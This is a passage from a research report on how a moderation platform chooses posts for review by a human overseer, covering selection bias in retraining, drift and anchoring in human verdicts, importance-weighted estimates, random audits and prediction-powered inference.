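Selected data transferred better when the task was to find names in text, where it beat random data even when used to train a different model. Perhaps names are scarce enough in random sentences that any reasonable selection helps. The classifiers in the study are small by current standards, and the results may not carry over to large language models, which are pretrained on a lot of text before they are trained on verdicts.

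But the problem can't be eliminated entirely. Van Tulder and Loog point out that selecting more of some cases means selecting fewer of others, and a later model may need the ones left out. In their example, there are two large groups and two tiny ones that each contain 1% of the cases. The selecting model can draw only one boundary. The best one separates the large groups but misclassifies both tiny ones, so the model mostly selects cases near that boundary. A more flexible model could classify every group correctly, but the selected data contain very few cases from the tiny groups. A random sample of 200 cases would include about four from those groups.

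Van Tulder and Loog's selection method gave every case some chance of selection and weighted the chosen ones to restore the original mix. The flexible model still learned more from random samples, especially small ones. Weights can make one verdict from a tiny group count for more, but they can't supply the information missing from verdicts that were never collected. On real datasets, the results varied with the data and the pair of models.

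*Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) suggests training a model on the selected cases and using it to label more of the pool, so that the successor can learn from both sets of labels. If that model is much weaker than the successor, its mistakes may outweigh the benefit of the extra labels. The paper recommends training the successor with and without the extra labels and comparing the results on separate data. For a platform, those data would have to include posts that the old predictor didn't select, or the comparison would favour whichever version did better on the old predictor's hard cases.

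### Retraining on reviewed cases

These biases can compound when the predictor learns from the verdicts, picks new cases and retrains, because a skewed set of verdicts can skew the next set. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found one step of this loop in systems that learn when to defer to a person. Class imbalance in the training data changed the mix of cases that the systems passed on, whichever training method the researchers used.

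*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example of a training loop that fails immediately. The system records outcomes only for the cases it accepts, and all of those turn out well. A model trained on them fits best when its only parameter is set to the largest value the designers allow. Outcomes from the rejected cases might have supported a smaller value, but the system never records them.

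The most detailed measurements come from Pinterest. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that looks for low-quality content among items that simpler software can't resolve. The model scores each item, passes those with low scores and sends the rest to reviewers. The reviewers label nearly all of the items sent on, but only a sample of those that pass.

Using six months of past data, the team simulated retraining the model each month on 50,000 labelled items and testing it on the next month's items. The main measure was the share of low-quality items that the system would miss if it passed the half of items with the lowest scores. Without retraining, it missed 21.7% on average. Retraining on a representative random sample reduced this to 17.7%. The best method reduced it to 13.3% by adding uncertain and recent items to a representative set, and limiting how far the mix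 could differ from the normal one.

In a separate test on the last month, the team tried less cautious ways of choosing the training items.

| Items used for retraining | Low-quality items missed |
|---|---|
| Random | 15.6% |
| Most uncertain | 16.0% |
| A hybrid selection | 21.4% |
| Items the model had got wrong | 71.9% |

After training on its own errors, the model put a smaller share of the low-quality items in the bottom half than the roughly 50% expected from a random ranking. Gao and colleagues attribute this to distorted labels. A likely reason is that most of the errors the platform can detect are false alarms, meaning high-scoring items that reviewers found acceptable. The opposite errors are among the items that passed, few of which are labeled. A model trained on the detected errors would learn that high scores usually mean good content, and would start to rank items backwards.

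A platform could make the same mistake by retraining only on verdicts that overturned the predictor's forecasts. The comparison between random and uncertain items is less informative, because it covers a single month and the difference is small. Pinterest also had labels for a sample of the items that passed, and it had 50,000 training items a month, while the head of policy gives about 600 verdicts a month. Gao and colleagues did not test retraining on escalated items alone, so their results don't show how quickly a predictor would deteriorate if nobody checked the cases it handled by itself.

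## Does the choice of cases change the verdicts themselves?

An escalation rule may affect what the overseer decides as well as what the predictor learns, because people judge a case partly by comparing it with others, and a forecast on the screen may sway them. So far, this report has assumed that each post has a fixed considered verdict, which deliberation reveals. The biases in the previous section came from which verdicts the predictor learned from, not from errors in the verdicts.

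### The cases that came before

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested whether people keep to the same standard when the mix of cases changes. In the first of seven studies, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots always came from the blue end of the range. For the other, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the students who saw fewer blue dots were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The group with the constant mix kept the same standard.

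The shift also appeared when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when the change was sudden. When blue dots became more common, the shift went the other way. In another study, asking people to stay consistent did not reduce the shift, but adding a $10 prize for the five most consistent participants made it about 30% smaller on the researchers' statistical measure.

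The last study is the closest to an overseer's work. In it, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. One proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching but is described as a remedy for it. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. On FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page, which seeks replication partners, a researcher reported in March 2026 that the first study's data gave the published result, but that a student had failed to reproduce the effect with new participants online. In 2024, Clearer Thinking repeated a related experiment in which women judged whether bodies were overweight as thin bodies became more common. The effect was about a seventh of the original size and not statistically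 significant. This is weak evidence against the effect, because both the original experiment and the repeat rarely showed ambiguous bodies, where the effect should be strongest. In *Biased judgments of emotion are resistant to changes* (McDonagh and Sweeny, 2025), participants saw happy and angry faces for a tenth of a second. Their bias towards seeing anger was the same whether 25% or 75% of the faces were angry.

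Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, did reproduce the effect online, with 51 people, and found that feedback reversed it. When blue dots became rare, participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue if they got no feedback, and fewer if they learned after each dot whether they had been right. The proposed explanation is that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious about saying "blue".

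Like the people without feedback, an overseer usually has nobody to mark a verdict right or wrong, because the overseer's own verdict is the standard. So if clear violations become rare among the escalated posts, the head of policy is more likely to become stricter than more lenient.

All these experiments used fast judgments, so their results may not apply to someone who spends half an hour on a case. Criminal sentences are closer to considered verdicts. In *Relative Judgments*, Leibovitch (2016) used the random assignment of cases to compare judges who saw milder crimes with judges who saw more serious ones. Those who saw milder crimes gave longer sentences and were more likely to exceed the sentencing guidelines. In *Punishing on a Curve*, Leibovitch (2017) argues that specialised courts punish differently from general ones because they hear a different range of offences.

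A head of policy who sees only escalated posts resembles a specialised court, and the range of posts they see changes as the predictor improves. Suppose the head of policy removes every post with a hostility score above 0.5. As the predictor learns to remove the worst posts on its own, the escalated posts become milder, and the head of policy's threshold drifts to 0.45. If scores are evenly spread, a predictor that learns the new threshold will remove 50 more of the 1,000 daily posts, even though the head of policy reviews only 20.

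The platform might also mistake drift in the head of policy's threshold for errors by the predictor, which could even drift in the opposite direction. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a very small neural network on a category that became rare. The network then recognised only 61% of the rare items, but all of the common ones. To find out which threshold the head of policy would endorse on reflection, the platform could show them borderline posts from both periods side by side.

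### Rare cases in a labelling operation

People who look for rare things often miss them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) first reanalyses laboratory data from students who classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when those cells were rarer. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. They received no feedback during the main task, so feedback can't fully explain the direction of the shift. Unlike in the dot experiments, the researchers told the students the exact share of cancerous cells in advance.

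Taking a majority vote made the result slightly worse. If each of three people is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

This is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below 50%, so adding more people who usually miss a cancerous cell makes the group more likely to miss it.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. In every version, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. A third of the images were test images with known answers, and people received feedback only on those. The researchers varied whether 20% or 50% of the test images were cancerous, and whether people answered yes or no or gave a probability.

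When half the test images were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. The researchers also *recalibrated* the stated probabilities, meaning that they used the test images to estimate how far people's probabilities were off and then corrected all of them:

corrected log odds = α × stated log odds + β

The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and α and β are the values that best fit the known answers. The table shows the share of cancerous cells missed when 20% of the test images were cancerous.

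| Source of the label | Cancerous cells missed |
|---|---|
| One person | 35–40% |
| One person, recalibrated | about 60% |
| Nine people, yes-or-no answers | 28% |
| Nine people, recalibrated individually and then as a group | about 9% |

An image classifier trained on the nine people's yes-or-no answers missed 24% of the cancerous cells, so it learned most of their bias. The full correction removed much of this bias, while false alarms remained low, at about 3%. But correcting one person's answers led to many more misses. Epping and colleagues say that individual corrections can be unstable when each person sees few test images, and can overcorrect when the target is rare. An overseer is one person, so they can't use the method that worked best.

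Epping and colleagues advise organisations to keep two sets of cases with known answers. The monitoring set should have the same mix as the real stream, so that the measured error rates are accurate. The feedback set can have a mix chosen to counteract people's biases. On the platform, this would suit the moderators who make fast judgments. The platform could use the head of policy's verdicts as the known answers and show moderators more posts with real threats than they would normally see. It would measure their accuracy on a separate sample with the natural mix, such as the random audits in the next section. The head of policy has no answer key to learn from, but the platform could still use a monitoring set to check for drift.

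### Seeing the forecast first

A reviewer who sees the predictor's answer before forming an opinion may give it too much weight, an effect known as *anchoring*. Suppose the platform escalates 100 posts and the head of policy, judging without the forecasts, would reverse 40 of them. If seeing the forecasts leads the head of policy to accept ten of those 40 errors, the reviews correct only 30, and the ten accepted errors enter the training data as correct answers. The predictor's measured error rate on these posts also falls from 40% to 30%, although its forecasts are no better.

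Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe a review process at Meta designed to limit anchoring. A language model grades conversations between businesses' chatbots and their customers, and people check a sample:

1. The model and a first reviewer grade the conversation independently.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
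3. If they disagree, a second reviewer sees both answers and the model's reasoning, and decides.
4. More experienced reviewers audit a sample of those decisions.

In judging whether one chatbot had completed its task, the model alone was right 75.6% of the time, people alone 67.9%, and the combined process 82.1%. For another chatbot, the model alone and people alone were each right 75.0% of the time, and the combined process 81.7%. Luo and Gao give no margins of error. They also didn't compare the process with one in which the first reviewer could see the model's answer, so the figures don't show how much blind review contributed.

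Meta's audits show the benefit of independent labels more clearly. The model had been in use for more than a year when auditors first compared its answers with their own and found that it was no better than chance at detecting failures that were the chatbot's fault. Luo and Gao conclude that the combined process had been compensating for the model's errors. Much later, the human reviewers' labels matched the auditors' labels on every measure. Luo and Gao treat this as a sign that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers' accuracy, not as proof that the reviewers had become perfect.

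In this process, the second reviewer makes the final decision on the hardest cases and is also the one who sees the model's reasoning. If the head of policy took that role, the verdicts used to train the predictor would be the ones most exposed to its influence. It would be safer for the head of policy to record a verdict before seeing the forecast, then reconsider if the two differ. The platform could act on the final verdict and use the first one to measure the predictor's accuracy.

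Like a committee, a process that escalates only disagreements misses shared errors, such as the one about the reclaimed insult. Blind review keeps the predictor's mistakes from influencing moderators, but it doesn't help if the moderators and the predictor learned the same mistakes from the same past verdicts.

### Cases that stay split

Deliberation can't reveal a verdict that doesn't exist. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied when discussion settles a disagreement. Each of 316 online workers decided either whether a product review was sarcastic or, using a written definition, whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

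Workers first answered alone. The system then formed groups of three in which one worker disagreed with the other two, and each group discussed the case in two rounds of written chat. Afterwards, each worker privately gave a final answer or marked the case "irresolvable". The case counted as resolved only if everyone left in the group chose the same answer. The analysis covered 308 groups, about a third of which had lost a member and were split one against one.

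The workers also chose reasons for their disagreement from a list. The table compares the odds of resolving a case when everyone in the group gave a given reason with the odds when nobody did, other things being equal.

| Reason for the disagreement | Odds of resolving the case, relative to groups where nobody gave this reason |
|---|---|
| It depends on personal taste | 0.12 |
| The text contains contradictory evidence | 0.23 |
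| The definition is unclear | 0.23 |

Other reasons, such as missing context or overlooked details, did not help predict whether a group would agree. The workers chose these reasons after the discussion, so some may have blamed taste or the definition because they had failed to agree. Groups were also more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another, which suggests that some people may have given in.

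The overseer is one person, so the equivalent of a split group is a case that the overseer would decide differently on different days. Suppose the overseer would decide to remove a post with probability *q* each time. Two separate deliberations then agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

That is 82% if *q* is 90%, but only 50% if *q* is 50%. A platform could estimate this by sending old posts back to the head of policy without the earlier verdicts. Sending back 20 posts would use up one day's reviews.

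If reviewers turn out to be split on a kind of post, reviewing one has less immediate value than the earlier calculation suggested, because the verdict is as much a coin toss as the predictor's guess.

The right response to a split case depends on why it is split. If the definition is unclear, the head of policy can write a better one, such as by deciding whether "threat" includes wishing someone harm. That decision may settle hundreds of later posts, so the case still deserves escalation. If facts are missing, the platform should find them first. Chen and Zhang (2023) built a similar workflow that measures ambiguity and disagreement separately, collects more context for ambiguous cases, and sends disputed ones to a discussion that produces new guidelines.

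If the answer depends on taste, more deliberation is probably wasted, and the platform should take whichever action does less harm. More labels may not help the predictor either. In *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling*, collecting more labels for disputed tweets did not improve a model that predicted their sentiment, but removing those tweets from the training data did. Removing disputed posts could be risky for a platform, because similar posts will keep arriving and the predictor might make overly confident predictions about them. Keeping them with a target of 50% would train the predictor to give similar posts a probability near 50%.

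### Rules drawn from unusual cases

Courts also use verdicts on single cases to decide later ones. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that this can produce worse rules than making them without a particular dispute in view. The argument has five steps:

1. Judges make law by deciding cases. In the words of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, the common law "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards".
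2. The principle constrains later decisions. Even a judge who only gives a reason has said something more general than the verdict.
3. The later cases differ from the first one. If the first case is unusual, a rule that suits it may suit the others badly.
4. Judges have to resolve the case in front of them, which makes it seem more typical than it is.
5. Judges therefore tend not to notice when a case is unusual, and the rules they draw from it may be systematically distorted.

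Holmes thought that only great cases and hard cases make bad law. Schauer suggests that ordinary cases can also make bad law, because they too draw the judge's attention to their own facts.

Schauer describes the traditional view that a live dispute helps judges by showing them the real people and facts a rule will affect. Rachlinski contrasts law that courts build one dispute at a time with law that legislatures make from the top down. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Sherwin finds the argument that there is a risk of bias very persuasive, but suggests that Schauer's overall judgment of the common law may be too severe, at least for its more traditional form. A reply in this spirit is that one case need not fix a rule permanently, because later judges see more cases and can narrow it. People who write rules without any cases may also overlook problems that a real dispute would have revealed.

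Much of Schauer's argument applies to a predictor, because each verdict affects later forecasts and the escalation rule selects unusual cases by design, as the previous section showed. A single verdict has little effect when the predictor already has hundreds of verdicts on similar posts, but it can determine the forecast when a question is new.

Suppose that, unlike in the earlier example, five of the 400 slogan posts include a photograph of an injured rival fan. Those five should be removed, and the other 395 should stay up. The system escalates one of the five because a mistake on it would do the most harm. The head of policy removes it, and the predictor learns to remove every post with the slogan. It now makes 395 wrong decisions a day, compared with an average of 200 when it was guessing.

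A slogan post drawn at random would have had an almost 99% chance of being ordinary. The head of policy would have left it up, and the predictor would then have been wrong only about the five posts with the photograph. Those five might still need review because they could do harm, but they are a poor basis for a general rule. The first verdict used to settle a new question should therefore come from a typical case.

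The argument that judges overlook how unusual a case is applies less directly here, because the head of policy may decide only the one post without stating any rule, leaving the predictor to generalise. A short reason can then help. "Remove it because it mocks an injured person" is more general than a verdict on one post, but it also indicates that the photograph mattered and the slogan didn't.

Before applying a new verdict, a platform can also show the head of policy ten other slogan posts and what the predictor would now do with each, which a court usually can't do. In this example, most or all of the ten would be ordinary posts marked for removal, so the mistake would be obvious. If each post takes a minute to check, this would take about a third as long as a normal review.

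### More reviews in the same hours

The number of cases can also affect considered verdicts. Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, studied a 2012 change in Israel's courts. Six new senior registrars took over some of the work in two of the six magistrates' court districts, and the number of civil cases per judge fell substantially. The choice of districts was unrelated to the judges' performance, so the change was close to a random experiment. It significantly affected how judges handled cases and how the cases ended, though the new outcomes were not necessarily better.

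The invented example shows how much a loss of quality would matter. Suppose the head of policy works for ten hours a day and always reaches the considered verdict in half an hour. With 20 reviews, the five one-off posts and 15 posts with unseen details avoid a loss of 65. Cutting each review to 15 minutes allows 40 reviews, but the head of policy now gets a share *e* of them wrong. The loss avoided is

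5 × (10 − 100*e*) + 35 × (1 − 2*e*) = 85 − 570*e*

This is more than 65 only if *e* is below 3.5%. Most of the damage comes from mistakes on the one-off posts, so it is better to keep those reviews at half an hour and shorten only the others. The head of policy can then do 30 short reviews in the remaining seven and a half hours, and the loss avoided is

50 + 30 × (1 − 2*e*) = 80 − 60*e*

The shorter reviews now pay off as long as fewer than 25% of them are wrong.

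Fatigue may also make the head of policy judge less carefully late in the day, even if every review takes half an hour. A queue sorted by immediate value puts the one-off posts first and the slogan post near the end. But a mistake about the slogan could lead to 400 wrong decisions a day, so that post should come early too. The platform could shuffle the remaining posts and later have the head of policy review some of them again. If verdicts from late in the day change more often than those from the morning, the platform is asking for too many reviews.

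## What corrects the bias, and what does the correction cost?

A platform that knows how likely it was to review each post can estimate what it would have found in the posts it left out. Every exact correction for selection works this way, so every post needs a known, nonzero chance of review. A ranking doesn't meet this condition, because it gives the top 20 posts a 100% chance and all the others no chance. The platform therefore has to choose some posts by lottery, which uses up some of the overseer's reviews.

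### Verdicts that stand for many cases

The standard correction multiplies each verdict by its *importance weight*, which is one divided by the chance that the platform selected the case. A post with a 2% chance of review gets a weight of 50, because it represents 50 similar posts.

In an earlier example, deliberation would reverse the fast judgment on 40 of 100 escalated posts and 45 of the other 900. Suppose the platform still escalates those 100 posts but also reviews each of the others with a 2% chance. That adds about 18 reviews a day, which find 0.9 reversals on average. The weighted total is then

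40 × 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 85

which is the true number of reversals per 1,000 posts. The method works because a post with a chance *p* of review and a weight of 1/*p* counts as *p* × 1/*p* = 1 post on average. But a single day's estimate can be far off. On about 40% of days the extra reviews find no reversal and the estimate is 40, while one reversal gives 90 and two give 140.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built a training method on these weights:

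1. When a case arrives, calculate a chance *p* of asking about it, based on the case and the verdicts so far.
2. Ask for the verdict with that chance, and store it with a weight of 1/*p*.
3. Choose the predictor with the lowest weighted loss on the stored verdicts.

They proved that if *p* never falls below some fixed minimum, the learner eventually finds the best predictor of the kind it can learn, so it can't get permanently stuck on a wrong threshold, as the learner that never asked about polite threats did. In the worst case, the method needs 2/*p*² times as many labels as ordinary training, with *p* set to its minimum, so a minimum of 10% could mean 200 times as many. In experiments, versions with better rules for choosing *p* needed substantially fewer labels than ordinary training.

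In one of these versions, *p* is the largest difference in loss between any two predictors that still fit the weighted verdicts well. If they all agree on a case, *p* is zero, but the guarantee still holds because a verdict on that case wouldn't help choose between them. Without that verdict, though, the learner's estimate of the error rate leaves out mistakes they all make, such as the one about the reclaimed insult.

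The number of questions also grows at least in proportion to the best predictor's error rate, whatever active method the learner uses. On the invented platform, even a predictor that knows the rule about the slogan gets about 5% of posts wrong, mostly those with unseen details. That suggests roughly 50 questions a day for someone who can answer only 20.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to systems that learn which of several experts should handle a case. Standard training queries every expert on every training case. The paper's system picks one expert at random and queries that expert with a probability that rises when the remaining routing rules disagree more about them. It weights each answer by one divided by the overall probability of requesting it. The system matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the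 queries, and saved more when there were more experts. But it has the right answer to every training case from the start. On the platform the right answers are the considered verdicts, so this method would save the moderators' time but not the head of policy's.

### Drawing from a day's queue

Plain importance weights no longer give the right average when a platform draws several posts from the same queue. It can't draw a post twice, so the chances change after every draw. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived weights that allow for this. They call the result LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator:

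estimated average loss = (1/*M*) × Σ *v*ₘ*L*ₘ

*v*ₘ = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*ₘ) − 1)

- *N* is the number of cases in the queue, *M* is the number reviewed, and *m* is a case's position in the order of review.
- *L*ₘ is the predictor's loss on that case, such as 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one.
- *q*ₘ is the chance that the system would draw this case at step *m*.
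- *N* − *m* + 1 is the number of cases still in the queue before the draw. Multiplying it by *q*ₘ shows how many times likelier the case was than under a purely random draw.
- (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) adjusts the size of the correction so that the average weight is 1 at every position. If the overseer reviews the whole queue, this fraction is zero and every case counts once.

Suppose the platform draws 20 posts from 1,000. The first post drawn gets a weight of 0.22 if it was five times as likely to be picked as under a random draw, and 4.9 if it was a fifth as likely.

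The noise in the estimate depends on how closely each case's chance of being drawn matches its loss. Farquhar and colleagues prove that drawing cases in exact proportion to their loss would give the right answer with any number of reviews. Nobody knows the losses beforehand, but a good guess still reduces the noise, while a bad one can make the estimate worse than one from a uniform random sample.

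A ranking can easily be adapted to meet the condition by having the system take the top case most of the time and a random one otherwise at each step. If some cases still have no chance of selection, the estimate is too low by their share of the total loss. For example, if the platform never draws the 500 routine posts and 5% of them are wrong, it misses 25 errors per 1,000 posts.

### Training and testing

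Farquhar and colleagues found that their weights improved simple models but could make neural networks slightly worse. For example, a straight line can't fit a curved pattern everywhere, so its position depends on which cases count most. The weights moved the line close to where it would have been with labels for all the data. For a neural network that recognised handwritten digits, the weights removed the selection bias, but the network did slightly worse on new images.

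The proposed explanation is that two errors had been cancelling out. A flexible network fits its training cases better than new ones, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new cases. Actively chosen cases are harder than average, which pushes the training loss back up. Removing only the error from choosing harder cases can leave a larger total error.

Later work supports the finding better than the explanation. In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021), Murray, Allingham and colleagues tested the weights on a kind of network that fits small datasets less closely. The weights should have helped there, but they made no difference. Murray and colleagues suggest that the weights add about as much random error as the bias they remove. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), one kind of network came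 out best without the correction and worst with it, so whether the correction is applied can reverse a comparison between models.

Weights can also lose their effect during long training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights changed what networks learned early on, but that the effect faded once a network could fit all its training cases. Counting a verdict 250 times makes little difference if the network already gets it right. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same pattern. However, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that weights keep their influence with a different training penalty, one that shrinks more slowly as the network becomes confident.

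These problems don't arise when a platform tests a finished predictor, because nothing is being fitted. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the weights for testing. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used LURE to measure how well language models classified text. A second model, which took little compute to run, predicted where they would go wrong. The typical error of the estimate was 32% lower than with the same number of random test cases. LURE remains a standard reference point. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) builds on it, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compares its own method with it.

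A platform can use each verdict for both scoring and training if it does so in the right order. It should record the forecast and the chance of selection before the review, use the verdict to score that forecast with a weight, and only then add the verdict to the training data. It can test whether to use weights in training as well.

### Two random reviews a day

The 1% error rate for the 500 routine posts is still the predictor's own figure. To check it, the platform could use two of its 20 daily reviews for a *random audit*, which means deliberating on routine posts chosen at random. Each routine post has a 2 in 500 chance of being chosen, so each error found counts as 250. If the true rate is 1%, the audit finds an error about once every 50 days. The daily estimate is then 250 errors on about one day in 50 and zero on the others, which averages to the correct five errors a day.

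The audit adds about 2 units of loss a day, because its two reviews save almost nothing on routine posts and would each have avoided a loss of 1 on a post with unseen details. The other reviews need no extra lottery, because the platform reviews all five one-off posts and can draw 13 of the 95 posts with unseen details at random. Those 95 posts are equally worth reviewing, so the random draw adds no loss.

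Now suppose that decisions on 100 of the routine posts are wrong 20% of the time, perhaps because the posts contain the reclaimed insult. These posts produce 20 errors a day, and the other 400 produce four. The audit finds an error among the 100 about once every 25 reviews, which takes 12.5 days. By then, errors on those posts have cost about 250 units and the audit has cost 25.

One error does not show a pattern, because there is a one in six chance that it came from the 400 ordinary posts. The head of policy could check by reviewing ten similar posts. If they come from the bad group, there is an 89% chance of finding at least one more error, compared with 10% if they are ordinary. This follow-up uses about 10 units, half of what the platform loses to the bad group in a day. But it works only if somebody guesses correctly what the bad posts have in common. The platform also has to leave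 the follow-up verdicts out of the weighted estimate, because it didn't pick those posts by lottery.

Without a follow-up, the evidence builds up slowly. The true error rate for routine posts is now 4.8%, while the predictor's figure is 1%. If the platform raised an alarm whenever a month's 60 audits found three or more errors, it would do so in about 55% of months at the true rate and about 2% of months at the predicted rate.

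Audits find common errors much faster than rare ones. Once the overseer has ruled on the slogan, the predictor handles the 400 slogan posts alone, as it does the routine posts, so the audit should draw from all 900. If rival fans turn the slogan into a threat and all 400 forecasts become wrong, two random reviews a day will catch one of these errors in about a day and a half on average. But drawing from all 900 posts makes rare errors slower to find, and the platform would wait 22.5 days on average to find one of the 20 hidden errors among the routine posts.

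### Choosing tax returns to audit

The US Internal Revenue Service has the same two aims on a much larger scale. It wants to recover unpaid tax and must also estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. It runs a separate audit programme for each aim. One picks returns that are likely to contain large errors, and the other examines a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year. Critics say the random audits burden honest taxpayers.

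Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the agency to test whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They used returns from the random programme for 2006 to 2014, for which they already had full audit results. In each simulated year, a method could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit, using 500 pieces of information about each return. The results arrived a year late, so the first two years' audits were entirely random. The researchers repeated the whole test on 20 subsets of the data.

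The simplest method, called greedy, audits the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. An optimistic variant also favours returns with uncertain predictions, and another variant replaces some of the greedy choices with random ones. All three estimate the tax gap from the model's predictions for every return. The researchers' own method, adaptive bin sampling, works differently:

1. A model predicts the underpayment on each return.
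2. The method groups returns with similar predictions.
3. It draws a group, favouring those with high predictions, and then draws a return at random within it.
4. It estimates the tax gap from the audited returns alone, each weighted by one divided by its chance of selection.

In the table, bias is how far the average estimate was from the truth, and spread is how much the estimates varied between subsets (their standard deviation).

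| Method | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Greedy with some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
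| Adaptive bin sampling, less noisy setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All audits random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The unbiased estimate cost $2.1 million, about 5% of the revenue from greedy selection. The true cost could be zero, because the confidence intervals for the two revenue figures overlap. Greedy selection ended up auditing many ordinary returns because its predictions were imperfect and the mix of returns changed every year. There was therefore less to learn from a lottery than there might be elsewhere.

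Noise was the larger problem. The typical error (the square root of bias squared plus spread squared) was about 19% for greedy selection and 31% for adaptive bin sampling. Greedy selection was therefore more accurate for a single estimate, despite its bias. Adding some random audits to greedy selection lowered its error to about 10%.

An agency might still prefer the unbiased method, because averaging independent estimates over several years reduces noise but not bias. The agency can also estimate the weighted estimate's noise from its own audits, whereas greedy selection's 16% bias is known only because the researchers had audit results for all the returns, including those the method ignored. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates unacceptable for many public purposes if they aren't guaranteed to be unbiased. A platform has more freedom and could use the model's estimate day to day,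 as long as it regularly checks that estimate against a random sample.

### Very rare cases

Random audits are of little use for finding very rare cases. When OpenAI built a moderation model for its services, about one in 5,900 sampled user prompts (0.017%) contained hateful threats. At two random reviews a day, the head of policy would wait eight years on average to see one.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used three methods at once to choose the training data for that model. OpenAI drew some prompts at random, so that part of the data matched normal use. It drew others from prompts that scored above a threshold for a category such as self-harm, and picked the rest because their scores were closest to 50%. It changed the mix over time, depending on which categories it most wanted to improve.

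Targeted selection found up to 22 times as many undesired examples as random selection and improved the model's performance on rare categories by up to ten times. These results predate current language models, but a random sample still contains few rare cases. The randomly selected part was still useful because it could reveal problems in prompts that the model scored as safe.

### Adding the predictor's forecasts

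A weighted count uses only the cases that somebody reviewed, although the predictor has a forecast for all of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine forecasts for every case with a small labelled sample and still get valid confidence intervals, however poor the forecasts are. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, extended this to samples in which some cases are likelier to get a label than others. To estimate the share of posts that the head of policy would remove, for example, the platform would average the following quantity over all posts:

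forecast + (verdict − forecast)/π if the head of policy reviewed the post, or the forecast alone if not

Here π is the post's chance of review. The forecasts provide a first estimate, and the weighted corrections remove their bias. With *n* posts, the variance of the result is

(1/*n*) × [variance of the verdicts + average of (verdict − forecast)² × (1/π − 1)]

Audits of routine posts are so noisy because of the last factor, which is 1 for a post with a 50% chance of review but 249 for a post with a chance of 2/500. Most of the noise therefore comes from wrong forecasts on posts that the platform had little reason to doubt. The best rule sets π for each kind of post in proportion to the typical size of the forecast error. In experiments, Zrnic and Candès showed that this approach can save more than 80% of the labels that classical methods need.

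These savings depend on knowing where the predictor is likely to be wrong. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, estimated a presidential candidate's approval rating from survey data, using a model trained on few examples. Its uncertainty scores were poor, and choosing people by those scores gave a noisier estimate than choosing them at random. Li and colleagues solved this by mixing the two:

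chance of review = (1 − ρ) × chance based on uncertainty + ρ × equal chance for everyone

They choose ρ to minimise the estimated variance. With enough data and a good estimate of the model's errors, the mixture is never worse than either method alone, and in the survey it was better than both. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same weakness by learning a smooth rule that turns uncertainty scores into chances of review.

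### When the machine readers disagree

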